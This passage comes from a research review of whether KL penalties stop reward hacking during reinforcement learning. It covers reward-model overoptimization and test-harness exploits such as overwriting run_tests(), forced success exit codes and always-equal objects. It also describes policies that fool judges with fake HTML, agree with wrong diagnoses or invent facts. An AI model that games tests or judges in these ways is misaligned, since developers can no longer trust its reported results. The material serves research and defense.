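Their result for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail if X and V are not independent. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true quality but varies widely among mediocre responses and not at all among the others. Selecting for high proxy reward then finds mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the true reward stays mediocre.

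To see which case applies in practice, "Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards for the chat model's texts were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were too. An adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

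The tails of these reward models therefore look light, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. If the errors were also independent of quality, policies should not overoptimize learned reward models, but they do. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

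A policy also might not be able to pursue a heavy-tailed exploit unnoticed. Replying to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online version of the argument, one reader pointed out that the extreme scores would have to occur during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. The post had said that such a policy might be impossible to distinguish from the reference policy by its actions, but it now says "difficult" instead of "impossible". The post also suggests capping how many times likelier any action can become. With a cap of 100, an exploit that starts with a probability of 0.01% can never exceed 1%, however high its reward. The cap would also limit legitimate solutions, so one that starts at 0.0001% could never exceed 0.01%.

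Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with a pass/fail reward, because a bounded quantity cannot have a heavy tail. An exploit can add at most 1 to the average reward, and switching to it entirely requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p), or 9.2 nats for p = 0.0001. But the encouraging result doesn't apply either, because the true reward is also bounded and the error depends on it, since a false positive can occur only on a wrong response. The outcome of pass/fail training therefore depends on the threshold and the reference odds.

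Designers can create a similar situation in a simulator by clipping the score. Clipping it at the level of good honest work removes the exploit's lead Δ, so the reference odds again determine which behavior is more likely. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can misstate the goal. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

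### Why real training departs from the optimum

The formula describes where training would end with unlimited time, a perfectly flexible policy and a correctly implemented penalty. Time matters because training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. The DeepSeek run described earlier sampled 512 responses per step, so an exploit with probability 0.0001 on every prompt would turn up about once in 20 steps. An honest solution with probability 0.000001 would turn up about five times in the whole run of 10,400 steps if training didn't change its probability.

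Flexibility matters because a network with shared parameters usually cannot represent the ideal mix exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the reference policy's odds among the passing outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. By his numbers, the second policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064, because its higher pass rate then outweighs its larger KL penalty. If the output that a network can produce most reliably is an exploit, the policy could collapse onto it despite starting with better odds of a legitimate solution.

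Many implementations also compute a penalty that differs from the formula. Older algorithms correctly subtract the log-ratio from the reward, so the pull back toward the reference policy on a response is proportional to ln(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as the response becomes more common. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that this changes the pull to 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. For an exploit whose probability has grown from 0.0001 to 0.5, the correct factor is 8.5 and GRPO's is just under 1.

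If we treat each response as a single action, as Liu and colleagues do, training under GRPO's version settles where r − β·(1 − π_ref/π) is the same for every response. In the worked example with the rare honest solution and β = 0.2, the exploit's share is then about 79% instead of 1.5%. Equally rewarded responses still keep their reference odds. GRPO also divides rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty further on prompts where passes are rare.

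Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) likewise conclude that GRPO's version of the KL penalty does not optimize the intended objective. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several versions of it. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss, where its average gradient is zero, made some runs unstable. Putting it in the reward made training stable and improved accuracy on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Their answer checker was exact, so the experiments do not measure hacking.

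Sharing parameters across prompts has a further effect. Li and colleagues isolated it in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. This kept the checker's error rate constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 44% of problems correctly, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. At the KL-penalized optimum, that 13% share would not change.

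They then trained without a penalty, and the fraudulent share did change. When each problem had its own wrong string, the share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same string, the share averaged 16% and accuracy 84%. The same parameters produce all the answers, so training on a problem that accepts the string makes it more likely on every problem, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. When every problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a string no longer made a difference.

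In that experiment, the increase for the fully shared string was within the margin of error, and the median run ended below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, however, the fraudulent share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. It rose by 66 points under GRPO. Very high learning rates amplified even the isolated strings. The finding that shared errors gain more or lose less than isolated ones is therefore more robust than any finding about whether either kind grows or shrinks.

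A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy's mix of honest and fraudulent passes, which here did harm as well as good. With isolated wrong strings, training without the penalty was weeding out the exploits. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 restored the original fraudulent share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

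Whether an error is shared or isolated may matter for code bugs. A submission that overwrites its checker can use the same trick on every problem, while a gap in one problem's tests lets through only certain wrong programs for that problem. Li and colleagues suggest this is why some studies of coding models find runaway hacking and others, such as Zhang's, find none. They have not tested the idea on a language model, and their exploits were single strings they had planted in the model.

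It does suggest fixing errors shared across problems first. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equally many false positives. One deleted a single string accepted for every problem, and the other deleted 64 isolated strings. Accuracy was 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second, and the gap was 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate.

### Reference policies that allow too much

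*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reference probability of an exploit will often be higher than designers expect. A language model's reference policy is usually an imitation of human writing, and an imitator has to leave some probability for things people would never do, because it cannot rule them out from finite data. A policy that stays close to the imitator may therefore still be far from the people it imitates. For example, if a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.0001, a policy identical to the imitator incurs no KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

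Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the demonstrator behaves normally until some new event happens and then maximizes reward. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the normal one before the event, so earlier data can't lower its weight relative to the normal one. If its program is k bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the normal hypothesis. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about k·ln 2 nats over its whole lifetime, or 14 nats for 20 bits. This limit doesn't depend on the amount of training data or the length of the episode.

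For a fixed β, this penalty applies only once, when the policy starts the exploit. Reward that accumulates over a long episode will eventually exceed it, so a penalty that looks strong per word can be weak over thousands of words.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy of the model played a student. A policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher and earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. As in the threshold formula, the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy had found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented learning. The researchers instead set a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

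Under a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because the reference model also predicts more silence once a conversation has gone silent. Under a 10-nat limit, the policy did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Under the 20-nat limit, longer conversations contained a larger fraction of empty turns.

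A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to switch completely to any behavior with a reference probability above e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations would be this silent, which would mean that the imitator overestimates the probability of silence, but they did not measure this in the training data. They also acknowledge that the experiment does not test an important step of the theory, that near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behavior. Silence was simple and earned high reward, but it is a single example. The study also covers only six policies, and no real network is an ideal imitator.

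The more limited claim, that simple exploits require little KL divergence, holds up better. A policy that always produced the adversarial text Kwa and colleagues found would diverge from the reference policy by about 1,340 nats, while the silent teacher needed no more than 20. A KL penalty therefore protects well against exploits that require a long, improbable string, but poorly against a short pattern that the reference policy readily continues. An exploit of a test harness can be a few lines of ordinary code, and the reference policy may have learned it from examples. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of the examples used to prepare six models contained hacking, and two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

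Changing the measure of distance does not fix an overly permissive reference policy. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction instead of by ratio, works worse than KL even with a perfect reference policy, because the only actions it makes more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward. They instead propose a reference policy that would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and would ask a person for help when the models disagree too much. If one of those models is correct, any policy within the KL limit of this reference policy is within the same limit of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference policy for a large language model.

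## How well does a KL penalty protect a learned judge?

A KL penalty is better suited to learned judges than to most other scorers. A judge is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often came from the reference policy, so keeping the trained policy close to the reference also keeps the scores trustworthy. The protection is only partial. Policies trained with a KL penalty have mostly outperformed those trained without one, but methods that more directly try to identify where the judge is accurate have done better still.

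### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

To see when a policy begins to exploit a reward model, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training, and collecting enough human labels for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

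The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise and the proxies' errors were all systematic.

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling involves no training: the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward R, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

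Best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gold reward returns to its starting value at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a policy at half the peak's KL divergence gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the peak's KL divergence gets 92%.

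Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

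Noise alone would not produce these curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for favorable noise, but the gold score would still rise steadily. With equal variance in the gold score and the noise, it would rise by half a point for every point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers longer than any it was trained on.

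None of these reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. They compare the effect to early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

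Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### Where the judge stops being accurate

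In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model's accuracy changes as the policy moves into unfamiliar text. They trained a language model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses. They called a response "supported" if every token in it had a non-negligible probability under this language model, and "unsupported" otherwise. They then paired responses from a PPO run with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the reward model and a gold model preferred the same response in each pair.

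The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its ordinary test set. On unsupported responses it agreed only 58.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The gap also appeared in two repetitions (71.6% against 62.3%, and 74.8% against 59.0%). The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so the policy was moving toward text that the reward model judged only slightly better than chance.

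A KL penalty slows the policy's movement toward text that the judge scores inaccurately, but it measures distance from the reference policy, which may not track the judge's accuracy. A policy can move far from the reference policy and still write text that the judge scores accurately, or move a short way and write text that the judge scores inaccurately. A penalty strong enough to prevent the harmful short move also restricts the long one.

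Dai and colleagues instead penalize only unsupported tokens, which are those with a probability below 1 in 10,000 under the next-token model. PPO trains a value function to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. When the policy writes an unsupported token, their method sets the target for that estimate to −15, lower than any reward the response could earn. Other tokens keep their ordinary targets. The next-token model shares a network with the reward model, so the method adds little computation.

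In Dai and colleagues' experiments, their policy's reward from a gold model kept rising at KL divergences where the gold reward had already fallen in runs with a KL penalty. They also had GPT-4o compare responses. After 158 steps, their policy won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while a policy trained with plain PPO won 46.8%, down from 50.8% at step 79. This test did not include a KL penalty, so it provides little evidence about which of the two defenses is better.

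Neither defense corrects a reward model that misjudges responses like those it was trained on. If it overrates flattery in such responses, behavior-supported regularization would count flattery as supported and wouldn't discourage it. A KL penalty would at least discourage the policy from flattering much more often than the reference policy does.

### Sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many exploits are sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to a response causes a large change in its score. For example, an odd piece of formatting might make a judge accept a wrong answer. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a sharp peak must be an error.

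Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to convert rewards into preferences. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most 0.5. People would then prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. If the judge's scores for the two differ by more than 2, it implies a preference of more than 88%, so it must be wrong about this pair. In general, let two responses count as similar if their distance is at most δ, let L be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, and let P be the probability that the policy produces a similar pair whose scores differ by more than K. If K is greater than Lδ, the judge's prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

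2·[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]²·P

A policy that settles on a broad plateau rarely produces such pairs, so the bound gives no reason to expect large errors there. To steer training toward plateaus, Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change:

maximize J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here φ stands for the parameters, J for the average proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty. This method is called gradient regularization. To estimate the extra term with little computation, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with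 the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

The proof does not fully apply to language models because it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance under which similar responses deserve similar rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Support for the method therefore comes mostly from experiments.

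### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea with reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves overall. *ProRL* (2025) had used resets to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training.

In theory, repeatedly resetting the reference policy is equivalent to using a weaker penalty. At its optimum, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so k rounds multiply it by exp(k·r/β), the same factor as a single run with penalty strength β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06.

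The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. When the two kinds of run should have reached the same policy, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets, and gradually lowering β closed only part of the gap. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summary to a reference summary.

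| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference policy | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In the 1-billion-parameter run that Ackermann and colleagues examined most closely, the gradient grew sharply after each reset, then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. They conclude that resets work because they give the policy time to settle on a flat part of the reward before moving on, which takes many extra training steps.

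Resetting the reference policy also removes the main guarantee of a fixed one, which is a limit on how far the policy can drift. If an exploit scores even slightly higher than honest work, its odds grow by the same factor in every round, and after enough rounds the policy can be arbitrarily far from where it started.

### Comparing the penalties

Ackermann and colleagues then compared gradient regularization with a KL penalty on three kinds of scorer, using Qwen2.5 models as policies. The first scorer was a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. Policies learned to follow instructions from it, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared their responses with reference responses. The other two scorers graded answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The other was a rule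 that compared the final answer with the correct one. The figures are win rates for the first scorer and test accuracy for the other two.

| Scorer | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
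| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped against the reward model at every size. All of these runs, with or without the penalty, also used early stopping based on the win rate during training. At 3 billion parameters, the penalty therefore added 8.6 percentage points beyond what early stopping achieved, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the two have the same effect.

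The language-model judge produced the clearest case of hacking. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9%. In the smaller policy's unpenalized runs, accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores rose sharply. The policy was fooling the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. With a KL penalty, the larger policy instead gained 18 points. The penalty barely helped the smaller policy, whose improvement from 20.7% to 24.2% is within the variation among three runs. Even the best policy trained with the judge was less accurate than every policy of its size trained with the rule.

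With the rule as scorer, the KL penalty made no real difference to the larger policy but left the smaller one about 8 points lower. The smaller policy started at 3% accuracy and had to change a lot to improve, but the penalty discourages all change.

The rule-based runs still had a milder problem, in which the policy favored the easier part of a valid reward. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3, and without a penalty the small policy concentrated on the formatting. Gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. The pattern was similar on MATH, a harder set of problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 57.6% accuracy with gradient regularization and 54.8% without. In the categories where the starting model had scored below 20%, accuracy without regularization rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then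 fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe both patterns as kinds of reward hacking, but no wrong answer passed as correct in either case.

The ranking of the two penalties is less certain than it appears in the table. In the math experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tuned neither β, which they set to 0.05, nor γ. But they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and found that the higher one helped, while the KL runs used the lower one. They also used GRPO's weaker version of the KL penalty, which is part of the loss. A penalty subtracted from the reward might have done better.

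They repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter preference experiment from scratch with two more reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty with all three reward models, but only by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate one, reference resets did best, at 42.4%, compared with 40.2% for gradient regularization and 38.5% for the KL penalty.

Gradient regularization could also steer the policy toward a maximum of the proxy reward that is flat but wrong, where a small gradient would look like a sign of safety. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they saw no such case in their experiments. But the checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, which accepted anything containing "python", seems to have had such a maximum, because a response that kept the word could change in almost any other way without losing reward.

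### Image generators

Image generators face the same problem, and their failures are easy to see. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects, colors and positions. The second measures how accurately a sign in the picture reproduces a given text. The third, PickScore, is a reward model trained on human choices between pictures. To detect hacking, they scored pictures generated from separate prompts with DeQA, a learned measure of image quality that was not used in training. Before this training, the model's DeQA score was 4.07.

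| Training reward | Reward before training | Reward without KL | Reward with KL | DeQA without KL | DeQA with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty preserved image quality with almost no loss of reward, though training took longer. On PickScore, quality held up without the penalty, perhaps because PickScore and the quality measures reward similar things. But the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalized model reached the same reward with better pictures. They still saw occasional hacking on some prompts.

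Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion using the same generator, with GenEval as one of their rewards. In their runs, the KL penalty mainly slowed training. Once runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, they showed similar hacking, such as missing backgrounds and repeated structures. The paper bases this comparison on looking at the images and gives no measurements.

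Different starting points may explain some of the disagreement. Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, and before training their model scored only 0.20 on GenEval. A model that starts at 0.20 has to move much further from its reference policy to reach a high score than one that starts at 0.63.

Later experiments also give mixed results on how strong the penalty should be. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty (β = 0.001) reduced early hacking of learned image scorers and improved the final result on the main task. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested several strengths with four reward settings on another generator, Z-Image, and found that stronger penalties did not consistently improve quality and often lowered the reward.

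*GARDO* (2025) applies the KL penalty only to the samples whose rewards are most uncertain. Penalizing about 10% of samples was enough to prevent hacking. The method also resets the reference model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, so that the penalty does not halt learning.

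## Does a KL penalty stop exploits of test harnesses?

At the strengths developers normally use, a KL penalty does not reliably stop a policy from exploiting a test harness. In the most direct test, four open models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths (β) tested between 0 and 0.02. A fifth model, which almost never cheated before training, cheated in all ten runs at β = 0.001. These penalties are far weaker than the theory requires, so it remains open whether a stronger one would work.

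### Exploits described in the prompt

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's training setup and Claude's weights are not public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, ran a version of the experiment with open models and software. Their models hacked consistently but misbehaved elsewhere only inconsistently. They also varied the KL penalty, so their work also tests that defense.

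Their tasks were programming-contest problems, excluding those that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. The test harness had three known holes. A submission could return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. It could end the program with the exit code for success before any test failed. Or it could add a configuration file that changes how the testing software reports its results. Each trick works on almost any problem. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and putting the reasoning in the right format earned 1. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally has no KL penalty, and added one.

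In the main experiment, the prompt described the exploits in detail and told the model not to use them. Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI (20 and 120 billion), each with the KL penalty weight β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each model learned to hack under most of these settings. In one run, the larger Olmo learned to hack and then stopped, but the change may not have been permanent. In several other long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation for this.

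The smaller Olmo hacked at similar rates with no KL penalty (β = 0) and with β = 0.02. It also learned to hack in six more runs at β = 0.02, with prompts that ranged from forbidding hacking to requesting it. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI trained the larger Olmo with three random seeds and also trained Qwen2.5-32B. Both models still learned to hack with the penalty on. The penalty also made the models' written reasoning less faithful to their behavior.

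The clearest cases of models not learning to hack came from runs with no KL penalty (β = 0). In these runs, which were part of a second experiment, the models had learned about the exploits from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, rather than from the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the exploits, the GPT-OSS models hacked too.

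Golechha and colleagues ran a wider sweep on the larger Olmo, with several descriptions of the exploits and values of the KL coefficient β up to 0.1. Lower values led to faster and more consistent hacking. A penalty of 0.1 may therefore delay hacking, or prevent it in some runs, though this result comes from one model.

These experiments were also a hard test for the KL penalty. The models could solve fewer than 2% of the training problems, and the prompt described working exploits. A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference policy on the same prompt, so the reference policy was also given these descriptions. On many problems, it may already have been more likely to cheat than to find an honest solution. In those cases, no value of β can make honest solutions more common than cheating. At β = 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss.

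### A loophole the model has to find

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used an environment where honest solutions were initially more likely than exploits. Qwen3-4B had to solve medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that a submission could overwrite this function by defining its own run_tests(). A submission earned 3 points for passing either the real tests or its own, and another 0.5 if its code compiled.

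In their first experiments with this environment, in December 2025, the untrained model exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of responses. Each training step sampled 256 responses, so an attempt would turn up about once every four steps. This was enough for the policy to discover the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it exploited the loophole in 79% of its responses to test problems. Some of the useless test functions it wrote returned immediately, some printed the results without checking them, and some tested only the simple examples from the problem statement.

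The later, larger study, by Wong and colleagues, used a KL penalty with β = 0.001. They trained ten policies for 400 steps and counted a run as hacked once exploits outnumbered correct solutions. With no other defense, all ten runs were hacked.

The same penalty also failed in two environments that used language models for scoring. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper, had introduced one of them, a medical chat. In the later study, the policy received half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis and a full point for a correct answer, but it still learned to agree more often. The other environment rewards short biographies for the number of facts, their accuracy and overall quality. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight on the number of facts, the policy filled its biographies with invented details. Its score for detail rose from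 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

A penalty of 0.001 therefore fails against several kinds of flawed reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty that stopped a policy from exploiting a language-model judge was 50 times stronger. Penalty strength may explain some of the apparent difference between judges and test harnesses.

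### Honest solutions as competition

How often the model solved problems honestly made more difference. On the standard training set, Qwen3-4B initially solved 20% of problems on average, and every run hacked. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones to raise the starting rate to 49%, only 60% of runs hacked, and the hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Extending these runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. This fits how GRPO scores each response relative to others in its group, since an exploit gets a smaller advantage when several honest solutions have also passed.

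At the KL-penalized optimum, such competition would protect honest solutions even better. A correct solution that leaves run_tests() alone and one that overwrites it earn the same reward, so the odds between them should stay the same as in the reference policy. In the December experiments, the untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems and tried to overwrite the function in at most 0.09% of responses, so the odds favored leaving it alone by more than 100 to 1. After training, 14% of responses were correct and also overwrote the function, while only about 7% of all responses, correct or not, left it alone. Overwriting had therefore become more common even among correct responses, which didn't need it to pass.

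Parameter sharing is a likely cause. On a problem that the model cannot solve, overwriting the function is the only way to pass. Because overwriting works on every problem, it can spread to easy ones, as shared wrong answers could in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. A strong KL penalty would counteract the spread, but at β = 0.001 the penalty has very little effect. GRPO's form of the penalty pushes against a response that has become more common with a weight of at most β, while the advantages that drive training are typically around 1.

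Developers could in principle measure the reference odds before training. *SimHack* (2026), which uses an environment with the same loophole and the same reward, samples 1,024 responses per problem from the untrained model to estimate how often it cheats and how often it succeeds. At an average cheating rate of 0.09%, 1,024 samples would contain only about one exploit per problem, so estimates for individual problems would be rough and the rarest exploits would not appear.

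### How strong would the penalty have to be?

The threshold formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the reference policy overwrites the function with probability 0.0009 on every problem, overwriting always works, and passing is worth 3 points more than failing. The table shows what the best policy would do on two kinds of problem, those the reference policy cannot solve honestly and those it solves honestly 1% of the time.

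| β | No honest solution: exploit | Solved 1% of the time: honest | Solved 1% of the time: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.43 | 50% | 85% | 8% |
| 1.24 | 1% | 10% | 1% |

By this calculation, the penalty in Wong and colleagues' study was about 430 times too weak to keep the exploit below half of the responses on an unsolvable problem. A penalty of 0.43 would do so with little loss of learning on the other problem. A penalty strong enough to nearly eliminate the exploit would also hold honest solutions to 10%.

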